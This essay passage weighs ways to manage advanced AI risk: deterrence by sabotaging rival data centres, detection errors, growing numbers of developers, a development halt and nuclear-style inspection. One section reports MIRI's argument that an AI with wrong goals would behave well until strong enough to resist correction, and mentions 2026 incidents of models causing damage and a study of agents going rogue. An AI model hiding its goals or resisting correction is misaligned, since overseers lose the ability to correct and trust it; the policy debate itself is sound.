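In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed that states deter one another from seeking dominance through AI far more capable than people. They argued that no state would try, because each would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with cyberattacks on the training run and go as far as bombing the data centre. They called this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and wanted to combine it with controls to keep dangerous AI from terrorists.

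The threat is believable in some ways. Large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect, and a government that expected a rival to gain permanent dominance would have a strong motive to carry it out. The arrangement also doesn't require rivals to trust each other. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted states to agree in advance on how such a confrontation might escalate, build data centres away from cities and allow some inspection.

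Its main weakness is that a government would have to know when to act. A missile launch is a clear event, but a training run that produces a dangerous advance in AI may look like any other. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how hard it is to judge progress even with inside information. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data, and researchers at both organisations were still very unsure how to interpret it.

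Suppose one AI project in 50 is dangerous, and a spy agency flags 90% of the dangerous projects and 5% of the rest. Of every 1,000 projects, it would flag 18 that are dangerous and 49 that are not, so nearly three-quarters of its alarms would be false. A country that attacked a data centre because of a false alarm could start a war between nuclear powers.

The threat would also do little about an accident in a project that no rival thought worth attacking. It might slow a race for a few years and give governments a reason to negotiate. As a permanent arrangement, it would have the same problem as nuclear deterrence, and warning would be less reliable.

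### Why long-term management could fail

The number of developers matters because each adds risk. If five developers each have an independent yearly risk of 0.1%, the total is about 0.5%. With 50 developers it is nearly 5%, and each would have to cut its risk tenfold to bring the total back to 0.5%. In practice, the least careful few might account for most of the risk. Amodei writes of "a sizable number of actors" that can build powerful AI.

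The number of developers will probably grow as training gets cheaper. If algorithms kept improving at the pace Epoch AI estimated, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $16 million in four years and $2 million in six, even if chips got no cheaper. People who obtain a published or stolen model don't have to pay to train it.

Narayanan and Kapoor use the same facts to argue against restricting who can build AI. They say that governments would need ever harsher controls as building AI became cheaper, and that one leaked model could undo those controls. They would rather give defenders powerful AI and strengthen defences before dangerous abilities become widely available, though they accept that governments still have much of this work to do. Their argument is persuasive for computer attacks, because a software company can send a fix to millions of machines in a day, but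 less so for a disease designed with AI's help, because making and distributing a vaccine takes months. Checks on laboratory supplies would help against such a disease, but a single failure could do great harm.

MIRI's deeper objection is that AI may adapt to whatever people do to control it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead its work, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers train AI systems without understanding what goes on inside them. A system with the wrong goals would have reason to behave well until it was strong enough to resist correction. Safety methods tested only on weaker systems would then have to work on the first try. If they are right, years of safe management would be weak evidence that later years would be safe.

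Narayanan and Kapoor see deception as an engineering problem that developers can address by examining a model's internal workings, using other AI to look for signs of deceit, and relying on outside defences if those methods fail. The incidents of 2026 don't closely resemble a patient plot. Mowshowitz describes the damage in the OpenAI case as mostly incidental to whatever the models were trying to do. This is somewhat reassuring about present models, because careless systems are easier to catch than patient ones, but it isn't evidence about much more capable systems. Mowshowitz also worries that companies preparing for deliberate villainy will miss other kinds of harm.

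MIRI concludes that governments should halt the development of more capable AI. But a halt would also have to be managed, because inspectors would need to watch for secret projects every year while falling costs made those projects easier to hide. If there were a 2% chance each year that the halt broke down, it would have only about an even chance of lasting 34 years. MIRI recognises that something more permanent is needed, and hopes that people with enhanced intelligence could solve the technical problem in the meantime. The halt, too, would therefore provide time to find a lasting solution, with a lower yearly risk but a much greater delay or loss of benefits.

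### What made nuclear management possible

Governments managed nuclear weapons under conditions that AI only partly shares.

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | AI in late 2026 | Could governments create it for AI? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Few actors | Nine states | A few leading companies, with others months behind | For a few years, at the frontier |
| Scarce material | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Advanced chips for training, but little for running a published model | Partly |
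| Visible forces | Silos, bombers and submarine bases | Visible data centres, hidden abilities | Largely, with inspectors inside companies |
| Slow change | Years or decades between new types of weapon | Months between new models | Only if the main rivals agree |

Kapoor and Narayanan contrast uranium, which is "genuinely hard to get around", with AI, which they say has no physical bottleneck. That is slightly overstated, because training frontier models still depends on scarce chips. Governments could control access to those chips to keep the number of leading developers small. But this wouldn't stop others from catching up with last year's models, and Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that restrictions provide a head start of a few months at most. That is still useful if software companies use the time to fix the flaws that a new model can find. It would do very little to help manage the risk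 indefinitely unless each new model came with a similar head start and defenders used it equally well.

Visibility is easier to improve. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the danger that AI agents inside the companies could go rogue. Companies are therefore willing to let some outsiders in, but those outsiders are more limited in what they can tell everyone else. In its later study of AI research at Anthropic, METR could publish its main conclusions, but the company removed most of the evidence behind them, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. A rival government would want that evidence most of all. New START's inspectors could count warheads without learning how they worked. AI inspectors would need tests that reveal equally little, and nobody has yet agreed on any.

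Slow change is probably the most important of the four conditions and the hardest to create. It gave NORAD time to learn from the false alarms of 1980, because the corrected system had to detect much the same missiles for years afterwards. By the time METR's reviews of Anthropic's July models appeared in October and November, a more capable model could have replaced those models. If AI development were slower, inspectors could keep up, defenders could fix more flaws and each safeguard would last longer.

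The closest nuclear precedent for an agreement to slow AI down is the ban on test explosions, which made it harder to develop new kinds of warhead but did not restrict existing ones. Governments can check compliance with that ban from far away because a nuclear explosion shakes the ground. Training an AI model produces no such signal, so an agreement would depend on inspectors in the data centres, and the United States and China would each have to let them in.
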